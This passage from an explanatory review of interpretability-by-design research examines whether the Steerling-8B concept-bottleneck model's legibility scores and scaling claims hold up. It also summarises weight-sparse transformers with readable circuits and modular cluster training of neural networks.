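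The direct comparisons cover a narrower range than the headline suggests. They include only the small models, which used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about a 50-fold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but the team did not train a matching model without concepts, so the penalty for including concepts at that size is an extrapolation.

The concept models' extra loss was not quite constant within the tested range either. In the fitted curves, ten times more compute lowered the loss of ordinary next-token models by about 13% and that of their concept versions by 15%. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. The concept models therefore started further behind, but the gap narrowed with compute. The team attributes this to the concept channels, which made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B. The better of two forecasts from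 the small models put Steerling-8B's loss at 2.61, and the actual figure was 2.72.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B but was almost 16 percentage points behind OLMo 2. The gap grew after the models were trained to follow instructions. On a partly different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored 33.6%, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five peers.

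Neither gap shows how much legibility alone affects performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training than its peers. The team attributes some of the model's weaknesses to having too little mathematics and code in the data and to masking too much of the text late in pretraining. The results show that a model of this size can be useful with a concept bottleneck, but they don't rule out that the bottleneck hurts performance.

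### Do the legibility scores measure legibility?

Madsen and colleagues also report that legibility improves with scale, based on four scores:

- **Concept loss** is L_concept on new text. Lower is better.
- **Independence loss** is L_indep on new text. Lower is better.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of the output score that comes from known and unknown concepts together, ignoring plus and minus signs.
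- **Concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a named concept promotes most strongly fit its name.

All four scores improved with compute in both families of concept models, although compute alone explained only 49 to 75% of the variation between models. Larger models did better mainly on the first two, while more training text mainly improved alignment. The next table shows Steerling-8B's scores after pretraining, after a shorter second stage on selected data, and after instruction training.

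| Score | Pretraining | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. In June 2026 it launched a platform based on Steerling-8B, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents as an alternative to "black box" systems. The company also defined the scores, and three of them largely measure what the training rewards. Concept loss and independence loss are training losses, and the reconstruction loss directly encourages a high concept contribution. Optimising a legibility score can improve the score without making the model more legible.

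A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects the concepts, because almost every label is absent from any given passage. In a test of the labelling model, passages received about eight labels each. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 labels the same small probability would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, gives better evidence. It reports an AUC of 96.2%, which means that a passage with a concept would score higher than one without it about 96% of the time. This AUC still measures agreement with labels from another model rather than from people.

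The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, and after instruction training it was higher than at the end of either earlier stage. One curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.16 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and another predicted 0.62. The actual value was about 1.55, which is better than the first forecast and worse than the second.

Concept contribution is the score most likely to mislead. Its formula is

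(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. If the known part contributes nothing, the unknown part 8 and the residual 2, the result is 0.8, although no named concept played any role. If the known part contributes 5, the unknown part −5 and the residual 2, the result is 0.83, although the first two cancel and the residual accounts for the whole score. The announcement's figure of "over 84%" also combines known and unknown concepts. It does add that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the concepts together carry most of what those tests need.

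The unknown channel may therefore hold much of what matters. From the second stage onwards, up to 128 unknown concepts can be active at each position, compared with 32 named ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that people can often name the unknown concepts too, by looking at the tokens each one promotes. Examples include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and typing errors. Most unknown concepts had coherence scores of about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones, on a measure the company calculated from the model's representations. A language model rated the two groups as similarly clear. But an investigator still has to name 100,000 concepts after training, much like labelling the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

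Concept alignment is the most independent of the four scores, because nothing in pretraining directly tied a concept to particular words. That changed in the second stage, when the team added two losses to make the model easier to steer. The first rewarded the model when adding a concept's direction to the hidden state made that concept active, and the second rewarded it for then predicting words typical of the concept. Alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77, so these losses did not inflate it much, but alignment scores measured after this stage are not a fully independent check.

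The claim that legibility improves with scale also depends on which scores are used. In the 2025 account by Ismail and colleagues, only independence improved as models grew. The ability to detect concepts stayed flat, as did the degree to which each concept favoured a few specific words.

None of the four scores can be calculated for a model without concept channels, so they can't show that Steerling-8B is more legible than an ordinary model. They also concern only the last step, from the hidden state to the choice of a word. If the model concludes that a contract is invalid, the concepts may show that "contract law" favoured the word "void", but the reasoning behind that conclusion took place in 32 transformer layers, which are as opaque as usual. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

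Steering the model by adding a concept's direction gives more direct evidence that the named concepts affect what it writes. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the chosen concept and for its quality. After pretraining, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59, which is nearly as strong an effect with much better text. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength of steering. After the second stage, steering scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

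### Removing most of the connections

Another way to train for legibility is to simplify the computation without naming concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

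The OpenAI team then looked for the smallest circuit, or subnetwork, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. To remove a unit, they fixed its activity at its average value. The circuits needed in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task. This makes the circuits more convincing than those Méloux and colleagues counted, which only had to be able to do the task.

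One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model produces.

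Another circuit detects whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of ten tokens, but only 0.05 in one of 40. The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would therefore cause the model to make mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure in new situations is the strongest kind of evidence on Shi and colleagues' scale, and none of Steerling-8B's four scores tests for it.

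*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the analysis to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

The evidence for readable circuits comes from simple cases. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Some units in the quotation-mark circuit also responded to other things in the training data.

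This method also sacrifices much more ability and efficiency than Steerling-8B's. Making a model of a given size sparser improved legibility but reduced its ability. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but the researchers could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models will probably never match the most capable ones, because they are so inefficient to train and run. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with added losses that made it possible to translate between the two models' activity at each layer. A person could then study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

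### Separating neurons into clusters

A milder constraint lets a network keep its connections but discourages those between different groups of units. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the units on each side of a layer into k clusters before training and measured

C = (sum of W² for weights within clusters) / (sum of W² for all weights)

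They then minimised

L = L_task − λC

A layer with weights of 3 and 2 within clusters and 1 between them has C = (9 + 4)/14, or about 0.93. Unlike the modularity score Q for evolved networks, C gives more importance to stronger connections. Ordinary training does little to separate units into clusters. The best two-cluster division that a program found for an ordinary image network had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters.

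To find out what each cluster did, the researchers first switched off all the others, then switched off only that cluster. In a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, one of the four clusters could identify deer by itself, and the network could not identify them without it. Another cluster did the same for trucks. The circuits for individual categories were also smaller than in an ordinary network.

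They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, while separating the matrices that feed its hidden units into four clusters. Most predictions then needed only one or two clusters, whereas many needed three or four after ordinary fine-tuning. Separation seems to do little harm to performance, since a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate clusters. In GPT-2, however, some layers could be separated more than others before performance suffered.

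The gain in legibility is also modest. Separate clusters would show someone studying how the network recognises deer which quarter of the units to examine, but they would still have to work out what those units compute, and the computations within a cluster can still be intertwined. The researchers measured specialisation and circuit size automatically and did not ask people to interpret the clusters. They noticed that the cluster for ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds, and suggested it might respond to pointed fronts, but did not test this.
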